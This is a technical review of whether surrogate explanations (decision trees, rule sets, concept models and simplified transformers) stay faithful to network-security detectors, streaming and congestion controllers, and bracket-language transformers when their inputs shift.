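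Those bytes contain nothing specific to VPNs. Each recording begins with the file's metadata, followed by packet headers. The non-VPN recordings all include an Ethernet header, but about 90% of the VPN recordings do not, so the same byte position holds different information in the two classes. Byte 49 is a protocol number, 6 or 17, in most VPN recordings, but it is part of the sending machine's hardware address in recordings with an Ethernet header. The tree's first rule tests whether this byte is at most 17. Two machines in the non-VPN recordings have addresses with a low value there, and the tree uses another byte to classify such exceptions.

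Jacobs and colleagues then changed these three bytes in the VPN sessions to imitate non-VPN ones. The tree's rules would classify all the altered sessions as non-VPN, but the network's average F1 stayed at 0.955 and its average recall at 0.956.

The tree and the network must therefore disagree on most VPN sessions in the altered data, though this is an inference, because Jacobs and colleagues report only the network's accuracy on that data. If 0.956 is the plain average of the recall on the two classes, the network still recognised at least 91% of the VPN sessions, since its recall on the other class cannot exceed 1. The tree would call all of those sessions non-VPN. In a test set with equal numbers of each class, fidelity would fall from 1 to 0.54 or less.

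The network evidently had other ways to tell the classes apart. Jacobs and colleagues altered longer stretches of the input to find out how far these extended:

| Bytes altered | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

*AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2023), a set of slides on the same work, points to byte 23, which records the link type. Its value is 1 in non-VPN sessions and 101 in VPN sessions that lack an Ethernet header. Altering bytes 32 to 63 leaves byte 23 unchanged. CART stops splitting once it has separated the labels, so it does not add a second byte that carries the same information, whereas a network can use many such bytes at once. The last row of the table may overstate how much the network relied on headers, because scrambling 128 bytes also produces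 inputs unlike any it was trained on.

The tree was still useful, even though it gave a wrong prediction about the altered sessions. It reproduced all of the network's answers on the test set using only three header bytes. That test set therefore cannot distinguish a network that recognises VPN traffic from one that recognises how a file was recorded. This conclusion holds however badly the tree does on other inputs, because it concerns only the original data, where the fidelity was measured. Finding out what the network would do if those bytes changed required testing the network itself.

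Jacobs and colleagues use their trees this way, to find suspected faults to check. They note that finding one actual fault is enough to show that a classifier can't be trusted, but that a classifier may still be untrustworthy if no faults are found.

### An attack that the tree would catch and the forest missed

In the VPN case, the tree predicted a failure that did not happen. In the next case, the tree would probably have predicted success where the model failed, which is a worse mistake for an operator deciding whether to install the model.

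Heartbleed is a flaw in encryption software. An attacker sends a short message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server fills out its reply with whatever is in its memory. Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest to recognise Heartbleed and 12 other attacks in CIC-IDS-2017, a widely used dataset of staged traffic that describes each connection with 78 summary features. The test data held only three examples of Heartbleed. Because it was so rare, they repeated training examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common.

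Trustee extracted a tree with 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, the tree first classifies a connection as Heartbleed if the largest packet the server sent back exceeds roughly 12,000 bytes. This rule seems sound, since the attack works by making the server send too much. But when Jacobs and colleagues removed that feature and looked for others, they found that the total time between the server's packets separated Heartbleed almost as well. In the recorded attacks, the connection stayed open between messages, so the gaps added up.

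They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool, but closed the connection after each leak. The packets were about as large as before, but the total gap was much shorter. The forest detected none of the attacks.

The pruned tree uses only packet size to classify traffic as "Heartbleed". If the largest packets in the new attacks were still above its threshold, it would have flagged all 1,000, and its fidelity to the forest on these attacks would be zero. This too is an inference, and the packet sizes are uncertain. The paper describes the maximum packet length as similar to that of the original attacks, while the slides describe the new attacks' "backward bytes" as similar to harmless traffic. Both can be true if the slides refer to the total sent over the whole connection. The inference applies only to the pruned tree, because the full tree might have checked other features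 before classifying traffic as Heartbleed.

It is also unclear how faithful the pruned tree was to begin with. The slides show a fidelity of 0.99 next to the three-branch version, but that figure more likely describes the full tree. The balanced data contain 14 equally common classes, including harmless traffic, and the pruned tree singles out only three attacks. Even if it labels everything else with a fourth class, it could match an accurate forest on at most 4/14 (29%) of the balanced data.

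The forest probably missed the new attacks because it used several correlated signals, including timing, which changed in those attacks. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, each grown with random restrictions on which features it can split on. Some of its trees would have had to rely on timing, whereas a single tree with free choice needed only packet size. Using several correlated signals helped the VPN network survive the altered bytes because its other signals were still there after the change.

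### A failing model and a failing surrogate

Results on new traffic often measure only the model, not the tree extracted from it. A third case, nPrintML, shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of failure. nPrintML turns the headers of a connection's first five packets into 4,480 features, mostly single bits. An automated search then chooses the model, which need not be a neural network. On CIC-IDS-2017, nPrintML reached an F1 of 0.999, and Trustee extracted a tree with a fidelity of 0.999. The tree's top splits use bits of the "time to live" field, a counter that starts at a value set by the sender's operating system and drops by one at each router. This counter distinguishes attacks from harmless traffic in the dataset because the attacks came from machines outside the network and the harmless traffic came from machines inside it.

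Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed the bits that gave away the class and retrained the model. With only one field of TCP options left, it still reached an F1 of 0.990. They also recorded about 12 hours of traffic at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and labelled it using alerts from Suricata, a rule-based detection system. The test set had 4,047 connections, split almost evenly between harmless traffic, denial-of-service attempts and port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. On this set, the original model's average F1 was 0.28. It recognised 14% of the port scans and none of the denial-of-service attempts.

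This is strong evidence that the model does not work on campus traffic, at least as Suricata labels it, but not that the tree stopped matching the model. The tree helps to explain one of the errors. Its rule for port scans in effect checks whether the connection's second packet is missing. Most scans in the training data had only one packet, but most of those on campus had a second, which attackers send to avoid triggering a defence. If the model missed the campus scans for this reason, the tree would have missed them too, and fidelity on those connections would be high even though both were wrong.

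Something similar may have happened with Kitsune, a group of autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their input. Kitsune learns from normal traffic and treats a large reproduction error as a sign of an attack. Jacobs and colleagues studied it on a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over cameras and other household devices. The pruned tree had three leaves and used only the number of packets from each sender over two time windows. The paper reports that the tree matched Kitsune's scores with an R-squared of 0.94. When the researchers slowed part of the attack to at most 90 packets per second, Kitsune's scores fell into the range of harmless traffic. The tree's scores should also fall, because they depend on packet counts. However, the slower attack also made Kitsune give unusually high scores to some harmless packets, which a tree with three possible outputs may not reproduce.

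High fidelity can become easier to achieve when a detector's accuracy collapses. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports results for detectors trained on traffic from Monday to Thursday and tested on Friday's, which had different attacks. The best one, a random forest, caught 28% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 0.06% of harmless connections. If half of the connections were attacks, this forest would flag about 14% of all traffic, so a surrogate that never flagged anything would agree with it on 86%. The same surrogate would agree with a perfect detector on only 50%, although its F1 score would be zero in both cases.

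### Repeating the extraction

In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) ran Trustee on Kitsune and three other neural-network detectors. The table gives the R-squared of each tree before and after pruning to 10 branches.

| Detector | Mirai, full tree | Mirai, pruned | CIC-IDS-2017, full tree | CIC-IDS-2017, pruned |
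|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | 0.000 | −0.956 | −0.018 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
| HELAD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A negative value means that the tree predicts the detector's scores worse than their average would. On the Mirai data, pruning raised the HorusEye tree's value from −1.365 to zero, but only by reducing the tree to a single node, which gives every input the same score. Pruning also reduced the ENIDrift tree to a single node, although that tree had been fairly faithful before. Comparing results across the two datasets doesn't test the trees under shift, because Kumar and Thing extracted new trees for each dataset.

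Two studies of the Kitsune detector report different fidelity on the same recording. With three branches, Kumar and Thing's tree had an R-squared of 0.697, compared with the 0.94 that Jacobs and colleagues report. It also relied on different features, including correlations between packet sizes. The mix of inputs may be one reason for the gap, since R-squared depends on it, though neither study tested this. Jacobs and colleagues used a subset with equal numbers of harmless and attack packets, while the full recording has more than five attack packets for every harmless one.

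Kumar and Thing also compared Trustee's trees with SHAP. For the inputs that reach a given leaf of a tree, they used SHAP to find the features that mattered most. They then calculated what share of the features on the path to that leaf were also among SHAP's top features. Averaged over three leaves, the share was 0.381 for HorusEye, 0.167 for Kitsune and zero for ENIDrift. They conclude that the two methods agree for HorusEye and conflict for Kitsune and ENIDrift.

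That conclusion is less well supported than it appears. The three values they list for Kitsune are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1, which average 0.367, almost the same as HorusEye's score. The HorusEye tree also matched its detector worse than a constant prediction would, so its agreement with SHAP offers little reassurance. Disagreement between a tree and SHAP would not prove that either method had failed, because when several features carry the same information, a tree may use one of them while SHAP divides the credit among them all.

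Kumar and Thing also ran the four detectors on slowed versions of the Mirai attack. Kitsune's scores fell the most, HorusEye's fell less, and HELAD's hardly changed. The results for ENIDrift were unclear. As in the original study, the tests covered only the detectors, so the trees' scores on the slowed traffic are unknown.

### Rules extracted from harmless traffic

Anomaly detectors such as Kitsune are a natural test of fidelity under shift because they are trained only on harmless traffic and then applied to traffic that includes attacks. A surrogate extracted from the same harmless traffic undergoes the same shift. This test is hard for an ordinary decision tree because the detector labels nearly all of the fitting data "normal", leaving the tree very few examples labeled anomalous to learn from.

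Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Genos*, deal with this by querying the detector outside the data. Their method first divides harmless traffic into groups with similar anomaly scores. For each group, it draws the smallest box that contains the inputs the detector classifies as normal, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature. It then samples points just outside each face of the box, scores them with the detector, and moves towards lower scores until the detector classifies a point as anomalous. That point sets the limit for the feature in the final rule. If the search ends without finding such a point and the score has barely changed, the rule omits the feature.

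Li and colleagues tested the rules on harmless traffic and attacks from two datasets, using four types of detector, two of them neural networks. Average fidelity was 97.8%. Trustee and two other tree methods, also restricted to harmless traffic, did worse, and most of them missed many attacks.

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Trustee was given only harmless traffic, its tree disagreed with an autoencoder on 40% to 53% of test connections. This only weakly confirms Trustee's difficulty, because on two of the three datasets the tree caught nearly all attacks and wrongly flagged about half or more of the harmless traffic, the opposite of the pattern in *Genos*. Some of the rates also repeat the digits of earlier published results with the columns swapped, so the percentages may not come from a new measurement.

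*Genos* also reports a score it calls robustness, the share of perturbed inputs on which the rules and the detector give the same output. This score measures fidelity on a shifted distribution, and it ranged from 0.989 to 1. It is good evidence that the rules tolerate noise in the features, but weaker evidence that they would match the detector on new kinds of traffic, which can differ from the old in many features at once.

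Detectors themselves show the same gap between handling noisy inputs and handling new kinds of input. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that a random forest still caught 99.8% of attacks after their features were deliberately changed within fixed limits. As the title indicates, this robustness is separate from the ability to detect new types of attack.

### From one traffic dataset to another

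Researchers now often test detectors on a dataset other than the one they trained on. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) compares a fine-tuned language model with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. When training and test data came from the same dataset, the two models' F1 scores differed by at most 0.004. The study also tested XGBoost with three sets of features. Its score on the original dataset barely changed between them, but its score on the other dataset rose and fell, so the same-dataset score did not indicate which features would fail to transfer.

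Fidelity scores could hide the same problem, but researchers have tested for it less in surrogates than in detectors. *UNAD+* (2026), for example, reports that a decision tree matched a random forest on more than 99% of inputs in each of two datasets. Those scores don't measure how well a tree fitted to one dataset would match the forest on the other.

The missing measurement would take little work. For the campus test, Jacobs and colleagues had the nPrintML model, the extracted tree and 4,047 connections in a format that both could take as input. Running the tree on the same connections and counting how often its output matched the model's would show whether the tree still described the model after the model had stopped working. This would not require Suricata's labels.

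## Controllers for video streaming and congestion, where actions change the inputs

A controller's choices affect the inputs it receives next, whereas a detector has no effect on the traffic it classifies. A video streaming service cuts a programme into chunks a few seconds long and encodes each one at several bitrates. The controller picks a bitrate for each chunk based on recent download speeds and the state of the buffer, which is the video downloaded but not yet watched. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but takes longer to download, and playback stalls if the buffer runs out. Each choice therefore affects how much video is in the buffer when the controller picks the next bitrate.

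An engineer might extract a surrogate from a neural network controller and let the surrogate pick the bitrates instead. Once it picks a different bitrate than the network would have, the buffer also differs, and the surrogate may soon reach states (the inputs at one step) that the network would never have reached. The connection and the viewer are the same, so this shift in inputs comes entirely from the surrogate's actions.

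While the network stays in control and people only read the surrogate, fidelity on the states the network reaches is what matters. Once the surrogate replaces the network, or someone applies its rules step by step to predict a whole session, fidelity on the states the surrogate reaches matters. A test set recorded with the network in control doesn't measure fidelity on those states.

### Small disagreements over a long session

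If a surrogate agrees with the network 99% of the time and the disagreements are independent, its chance of matching the network through 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 95% agreement, the chance is 0.6%.

It is a strong assumption that disagreements at different steps are independent. In sessions of 100 steps, 99% agreement means an average of one disagreement per session. The surrogate would never match a whole session if every session had exactly one disagreement, but it would match 99% of sessions if all the disagreements fell in the other 1%. A tester can see which case is closer to the truth by counting the complete sessions without a disagreement in ordinary test data. This works because, under the same outside conditions, the two models follow the same path until they first disagree.

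Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed how mistakes can accumulate after a model that learns to copy an expert first goes wrong. Here the model is the surrogate and the expert is the network. Let T be the number of steps and ε the share of the network's own states on which the surrogate disagrees with it. At each step, the surrogate has a chance of at most about ε of making its first mistake, and it could then go wrong on all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Summed over T steps, this bounds the expected number of mistakes at T²ε. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 100, so it allows a mistake at every step. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the expected number would be 1.

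Some tasks do show this quadratic growth. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before. If the model is wrong 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item, his formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 items when it uses its own previous output.

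Mistakes do less damage if the network could recover from them. Let u be the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the network takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the surrogate then loses at most uTε more reward in total than the network, where ε is now the rate of disagreement on the surrogate's own states. In streaming, u is often small because the buffer refills after a poor choice. In balancing a pole on a cart, one wrong push can let the pole fall and lose all the remaining reward, so u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again.

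### Collecting the states that the surrogate reaches

Ross and colleagues propose an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that fits the surrogate to the states it will actually meet:

1. Run the network, record its states and actions, and fit a surrogate to them.
2. Run the surrogate and record the states it reaches.
3. Run the network on each of those states to get the action it would have chosen.
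4. Add the results to all the earlier data and fit a new surrogate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the surrogate that does best on validation data.

Trustee also adds cases in rounds, but from a fixed dataset, whereas DAgger gathers states that the network might never have reached by itself. With enough rounds, at least one of DAgger's surrogates has an error, on the states it reaches itself, only slightly above the lowest error that any single surrogate of the same type could achieve on all the states collected. The proof needs a convex loss function, which ordinary tree learners don't have. That lowest error can also be high. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted in this way perform badly when a tree can't approximate the original model well.

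DAgger treats all disagreements alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted it to decision trees and gave each state s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a).

V(s) is the expected total reward from state s onwards when the network follows its usual policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the network takes action a first and then follows that policy. A state's weight is large when the worst action would greatly reduce the reward, and close to zero when the choice of action hardly affects it. The VIPER algorithm samples states in proportion to these weights before fitting each tree.

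Bastani and colleagues construct a game of T steps to show why weights are needed. The best policy earns T points. A policy that always moves left earns nothing, even though the share of steps on which it disagrees with the best policy shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer. For a policy that always moves right, that share does not shrink, but the policy scores less than one point below the best. Both shares are measured on the states that the policy itself reaches, so plain agreement can rank two surrogates in the wrong order even on the right distribution.

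VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and achieved perfect scores on the video game Pong and on the cart and pole. Bastani and colleagues then used the trees to prove properties of a controller, which is very hard to do with a large network. When they checked a tree for a simplified version of Pong, they found a case in which it would lose the ball, and they fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer. Such proofs apply only to the tree, which is enough if the tree is used as the controller.

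### Similar performance from different actions

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies these ideas to internet traffic with a tool called Metis. When the tree strays from the network's path, Metis returns control to the network and records the network's actions, so the data also include its recoveries. Metis then resamples the states with VIPER's weights, refits the tree and prunes it.

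Metis was tested on Pensieve, which picks video bitrates, and AuTO, which schedules data flows in a data centre. Pensieve's quality score rewards high bitrates and penalises stalls and abrupt changes in bitrate. With a 200-leaf decision tree in control, the average score was within 0.6% of Pensieve's on recorded mobile and broadband connections. For AuTO, performance fell by less than 2%.

The trees matched the networks' actions much less closely, with agreement of 84.3% for Pensieve and 93.6% for the part of AuTO that schedules long flows. If disagreements were independent, the tree would match Pensieve for ten chunks in a row, or 40 seconds of video, only about 18% of the time. Meng and colleagues describe the test data as samples from the original systems, so the agreement rates probably apply to states that the networks reached.

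A surrogate can perform well even when its choices differ from the network's, because many choices lead to nearly the same result. Downloading a slightly larger chunk makes little difference when the buffer level and connection speed are moderate, but downloading a huge chunk causes a long stall when the buffer is almost empty. VIPER's weights help the tree choose correctly when a mistake would do the most harm. They improved the quality score on 73% of the recorded connections, with a median gain of 1.5%.

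A surrogate may perform better if it copies the network less closely. Pensieve rarely picks two of its six bitrates, 1,200 and 2,850 kilobits per second. On a simulated connection with a steady bandwidth of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice was always 2,850, but Pensieve picked it only 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1,850 and 4,300. The surrogate tree switched in the same way. Meng and colleagues then repeated the examples of the two rare bitrates until each made up about 1% of the fitting data. The new tree presumably picked those bitrates more often than Pensieve did, and its quality score was about 1% higher than Pensieve's on average.

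The steady connections are also a small test under shift, because real connections vary in speed. The tree reproduced Pensieve's fault on them, which is encouraging. But two controllers can switch between the same bitrates at different moments, and Meng and colleagues do not report how many of the tree's choices matched Pensieve's. They say that how well the trees generalise to other connections still needs investigation.

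An engineer who wants a faster controller can accept the tree based on its performance. For example, the tree made AuTO's decisions about 27 times faster. Someone who wants to know why Pensieve picked a certain bitrate has more reason to doubt the tree, because it picks a different bitrate for about one chunk in six.

Performance is also harder to measure than agreement. In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial on Puffer, a public website that streams live television. Only 3% of streams had any stalls, so even with a year of viewing for each controller, a 20% improvement in stalled time would have been indistinguishable from chance. Replaying recorded connections avoids this problem because both controllers face the same conditions, but when Yan and colleagues tried it, the results differed markedly from those on live traffic. Agreement can be checked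 at every chunk, so a few thousand randomly chosen chunks are enough to measure it to within about one percentage point.

### From an embedding to named concepts

Patel, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Agua*, built a surrogate that describes a controller's choices in terms an engineer might use, such as "rapidly depleting buffer". Its formula is

g(x) = W δ(h(x)) + b.

Here h(x) is the network's embedding of the input x, the list of numbers that its inner layers compute. The function δ is a small neural network that turns the embedding into probabilities that each concept is present at a low, medium or high level. The weights W and constants b turn those probabilities into scores for the possible actions. To explain an action, Agua lists the concepts that contributed most to its score.

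To train δ, Patel and colleagues had a language model describe each input, then used a text-embedding model to measure how similar the description was to each concept. The finished surrogate uses neither model.

One comparison of Agua with Trustee covers three systems. Gelato picks video bitrates for the Puffer streaming service, Aurora sets how fast a computer sends data to avoid congestion, and LUCID detects floods of malicious traffic. Fidelity here means how often the surrogate and the original network give the same output.

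| System | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gelato (video) | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Aurora (congestion) | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| LUCID (attack detection) | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The Agua figures are for a version that used GPT-4o to describe the inputs. A version that used Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, scored at most 0.004 lower.

For Gelato and Aurora, Patel and colleagues ran the original controller in its usual environment and recorded its inputs and outputs. They collected 4,000 pairs for Gelato, for training and testing combined, and 2,000 training and 4,000 test pairs for Aurora. For LUCID, they used 1,000 training and 450 test samples from CIC-DDoS2019, a public attack dataset. *Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations* (Patel, Han and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same approach, states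 explicitly that the test inputs came from held-out Puffer recordings made with the original controller running. The table therefore reports fidelity in states the network itself reached and under familiar conditions.

The gap between Agua and Trustee's full tree is small for LUCID, at about four of the 450 test samples. It matters more for Gelato. If disagreements were independent, Agua would match the controller for 100 chunks in a row (a little over three minutes on Puffer) 18% of the time, and the full tree would do so 0.4% of the time.

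Trustee's result for Aurora is so low that the tree is useless as an explanation. Patel and colleagues attribute the low score to the trade-off between fidelity and complexity, but that doesn't easily explain the result for the full, unpruned tree. It scored slightly lower than the pruned tree, which suggests overfitting. A tree trained on 2,000 raw inputs is also at a disadvantage against a surrogate that starts from features the controller has already learned.

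### Newer traffic, other connections and noise

Patel and colleagues compared Puffer connections from April and May 2021, which Gelato had trained on, with connections from June 2024. They ran Gelato on both sets and used Agua to find the three main concepts in each recording. Volatile throughput and rapidly depleting buffers were more common in 2024, and stable buffers were less common. Retraining Gelato on the kinds of recording that the 2021 data lacked improved its performance more than retraining it on all the new data.

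Agua's fidelity is not reported separately for 2021 and 2024, so part of the apparent change could come from the surrogate. δ may label concepts less reliably on newer traffic, although the success of the retraining suggests that the labels were at least useful.

Patel and colleagues also ran Gelato on 3G, 4G, 5G and broadband connections to test whether they could use a few examples of one type to find similar ones in a larger collection. This test used the concept labels but not the surrogate, and they report no fidelity for any of the four types, either in the main text or in the appendix. The appendix does report how fidelity changes with the number of concepts, and how closely the language model's descriptions match human ones.

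Their robustness tests do not measure how well the surrogate matches the network. One test measures how stable the explanations are by adding about 5% noise to the inputs and checking how many of an explanation's top five concepts stay in the top five. The share was close to 0.9 for all three systems. Picking five concepts at random would already give an average of 0.63 for Aurora, which has only eight concepts, 0.5 for LUCID, which has ten, and 0.31 for Gelato, which has sixteen.

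The dates alone are a poor guide to how much fidelity would have fallen by 2024. Yan and colleagues tested a streaming controller whose neural network predicts download times. Versions trained between February and May 2019 did no detectably worse in August than one retrained every day, but a version trained on simulated connections did terribly on live traffic. The source of the data mattered far more than a gap of a few months. However, these results measure a model's performance rather than a surrogate's fidelity, and three years is a much longer gap.

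### What the shared embedding does for transfer

Using the network's embedding, h(x), should help Agua match the network on new inputs. If the embedding ignores some feature of the input, a change in that feature affects neither model. Both outputs depend on the input only through h(x), so the total variation bound described earlier also holds for the distance between the distributions of embeddings. That distance is never greater than the distance between the input distributions, and can be much smaller.

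But new traffic can also produce new embeddings, and δ was trained on only a few thousand. On embeddings unlike those, δ and the network's remaining layers may extrapolate differently.

Sharing the embedding also leaves much of the network unexplained. A tree shows how measurements lead to an action, while Agua's readable part begins only after h and δ have turned those measurements into concepts. In the extreme case, a surrogate could take the inputs to the network's last step and copy that step, which would match the network on every distribution but explain almost nothing about it.

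One of Patel and colleagues' examples shows the difficulty. Aurora's sending rate swung widely on a stable connection, and Agua's main concept at those moments was "rapidly increasing latency". They concluded that Aurora's representation of latency was distorted. After they added average latency and a longer history to its inputs and changed two training settings, the swings stopped. The diagnosis may well be right, but the explanation could not show which measurements had caused the distortion, or rule out that δ had mislabelled the embedding. Because the repair changed several things at once, its success doesn't establish whether the diagnosis was right.

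### Whether the concepts cover the embedding

Agua can only express a choice through the concepts on its list. Niedermayer, Monschein and Waldhorst (2026), in *Measuring Concept Completeness for Explainability in AI-Driven Network Functions*, tested whether the lists leave much out. They represented each concept as a direction in the embedding space and calculated how much of the embeddings' variance lies in the span of these directions. The share was 13.3% for video, 8.7% for congestion control and 12.7% for attack detection.

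By this measure, the concepts miss most of the variation. However, the embeddings had 3,096 dimensions in all three cases. Three unrelated systems are unlikely to have inner layers of the same size, so the figures may describe the text embeddings that Agua uses for labelling rather than the systems' own embeddings.

Niedermayer and colleagues argue that a low share is expected with so many dimensions, many of them noise. They therefore add a second score, for which they keep only the directions in which the embeddings vary most and find how much of the total variance they can keep while the concepts still cover it almost completely. A chart in the paper gives 64% for video, 58% for attack detection and 76% for congestion control, though the text roughly swaps the first two figures. They call completeness "moderate" for video and attack detection and "substantial" for congestion control.

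These labels are too favorable, because the second score hardly depends on what the concepts mean. Eight vectors almost always span eight dimensions, so eight random vectors would also completely cover the eight directions with the most variance. Congestion control probably scores highest because its variance is concentrated in a few directions.

Neither score tracks fidelity. Agua matched LUCID on every test sample, even though its concepts for attack detection scored lowest on the second measure. An action may depend on a small part of the embedding, and Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss features that vary little but determine the output. These features are a particular risk when the inputs shift, because a feature that barely varies in the test data could vary widely on another kind of connection.

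## Simplified transformers tested on unseen bracket structures and programming languages

To understand a language model, researchers often keep only the directions in which its internal representations vary most. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a model simplified in this way still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. Their surrogate is the original network with one part simplified, so any disagreement between the two must come from that part.

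The part is attention, which moves information between positions in a text. It is central to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. For each position, an attention head computes two lists of numbers, a query q and a key k. The weight that position i gives to position j is

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ),

where the sum runs over all positions up to i. The weights add up to 1, and the head's output is a weighted average of information from those positions.

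### A language made of brackets

Most of the experiments used a Dyck language, which is a set of strings of balanced brackets. In the string ([])[], for example, every closing bracket matches the most recent bracket that is still open. Ignoring bracket types, its structure is open, open, close, close, open, close, and its maximum nesting depth is 2. The language in the experiments had 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening bracket, so the model had to look back to find the right type.

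They trained a transformer on 200,000 strings. It has two layers, with one attention head per layer, and represents each position with 32 numbers. It seems to work much like an algorithm other researchers had written by hand. The first layer subtracts the number of closing brackets from the number of opening ones to get the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket. All the simplifications below apply to the second layer.

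Each of the four test sets has 20,000 strings:

- **Seen structures:** structures that occur in the training data, with different types of bracket.
- **Short unseen structures:** new structures with a length of at most 32.
- **Long unseen structures:** new structures with a length above 32.
- **Greater depth:** strings that reach a depth of at least 10, from a language that allows 20.

The split by length was needed because only short structures are likely to recur. There are 42 balanced structures of 10 brackets but about 2.7 million of 28 brackets, the most in any string in the seen set. If all the unseen structures had been in one set, longer strings rather than new structures could have caused a fall in fidelity.

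### Three ways to simplify attention

Friedman and colleagues compared three simplifications:

- **Projection:** They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition to rank directions by how much of the data each accounts for. They then projected every key and query onto the top few directions, called singular vectors, before computing the weights.
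- **Clustering:** They grouped the same keys and queries into clusters and replaced each new key or query with the nearest cluster centre.
- **One-hot attention:** They gave all the weight to the position with the highest score and none to the others.

Projection and clustering depend on the training data, which determine the directions and the cluster centres. One-hot attention uses no data.

They measured how often the original and simplified models made the same final prediction, which is agreement, and how much their attention patterns differed. For the latter they used the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If p and r are the two sets of weights and m is their average, the divergence is

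JSD(p, r) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ r log₂(r/m).

The divergence is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns that put weight on entirely different positions. For example, if the original model gives one bracket a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1, while the simplified model gives the first all the weight, the divergence is about 0.05. The two models can still make the same prediction, especially if both brackets are of the same type.

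### Simplified models that generalise worse

A simplified model that kept four of the 32 dimensions matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions on seen structures. It disagreed much more often on unseen structures, where the original was still almost always right. Simplifying the model by clustering produced the same pattern. Someone using either simplified model to predict the original's behavior on unseen structures would have expected many mistakes that the original did not make.

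When the simplified models erred on short unseen structures, they usually gave the most weight to a position an even distance before the correct one. One of the leading directions separates odd depths from even ones, so projection preserves that distinction but can blur the difference between, for example, depths 4 and 6. Friedman and colleagues argue that such coarse features are enough for easy strings, but that the original model relies on finer ones to generalise.

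The original model was about 75% accurate at greater bracket depths. An eight-dimensional version made similar mistakes at shallow depths, but it often failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original still succeeded. The original may represent deeper brackets partly in directions that matter little for the training strings, so projection removes those directions.

Including unfamiliar strings in the data used for simplification might reduce the gap but may not close it, because projection can still drop features that vary little yet determine some outputs. The same risk applies to Agua's concepts.

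An ordinary held-out test set would also have shown much of the gap on unseen structures. Friedman and colleagues drew new strings from the training distribution, and almost all of them had unseen structures. The results on these strings were nearly identical to those on long unseen structures. The seen structures, which they use as the in-distribution test, are therefore an unusually short and easy sample of the training distribution. Only the greater-depth set goes beyond that distribution.

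### A simplified model that generalises better

The model with one-hot attention closely matched the original on seen structures and on both sets of unseen ones. At greater depth, agreement fell, and the one-hot model was slightly more accurate than the original. Without the tests at greater depth, the simplified model would have appeared robust.

The original model often fails on deeply nested strings even when it gives the correct bracket the largest attention weight, because it gives too much weight to the others. Suppose the correct bracket is square and has a weight of 0.4, while two round brackets have 0.3 each. The weighted average then contains more information about round brackets than square ones, so the model may predict a round one. One-hot attention uses only the square bracket and avoids this mistake, so the simplified model hides a weakness of the original.

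As in the earlier DNA example, similar accuracy does not guarantee close agreement. If the original model were right 75% of the time and the simplified model 77%, they could agree on as few as 52% of predictions.

A simplified model can underestimate or overestimate how well the network generalises, depending on what the simplification removes. Projection and clustering led to underestimates because they removed detail that the network needed for harder strings, while one-hot attention led to overestimates because it removed interference. Neither error was visible on the seen structures.

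### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in about 202,000 Java functions. No function in the training data nested brackets more than three deep. The test sets contained other Java functions of the same depth, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. The researchers simplified one head at a time by projection and counted how often the model's prediction stayed the same, mainly on characters that the original model predicted correctly.

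Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification (p ≤ 0.005), but the test compared only three training runs. This result is good evidence that retraining the model would produce the same gap, but weaker evidence about other programming languages.

Deeper nesting in Java produced no noticeable gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code the next bracket is often predictable from the surrounding text, so the model depends less on precise matching. In line with this, the gap for closing brackets grew somewhat when they randomized the bracket types in the code and added more types.

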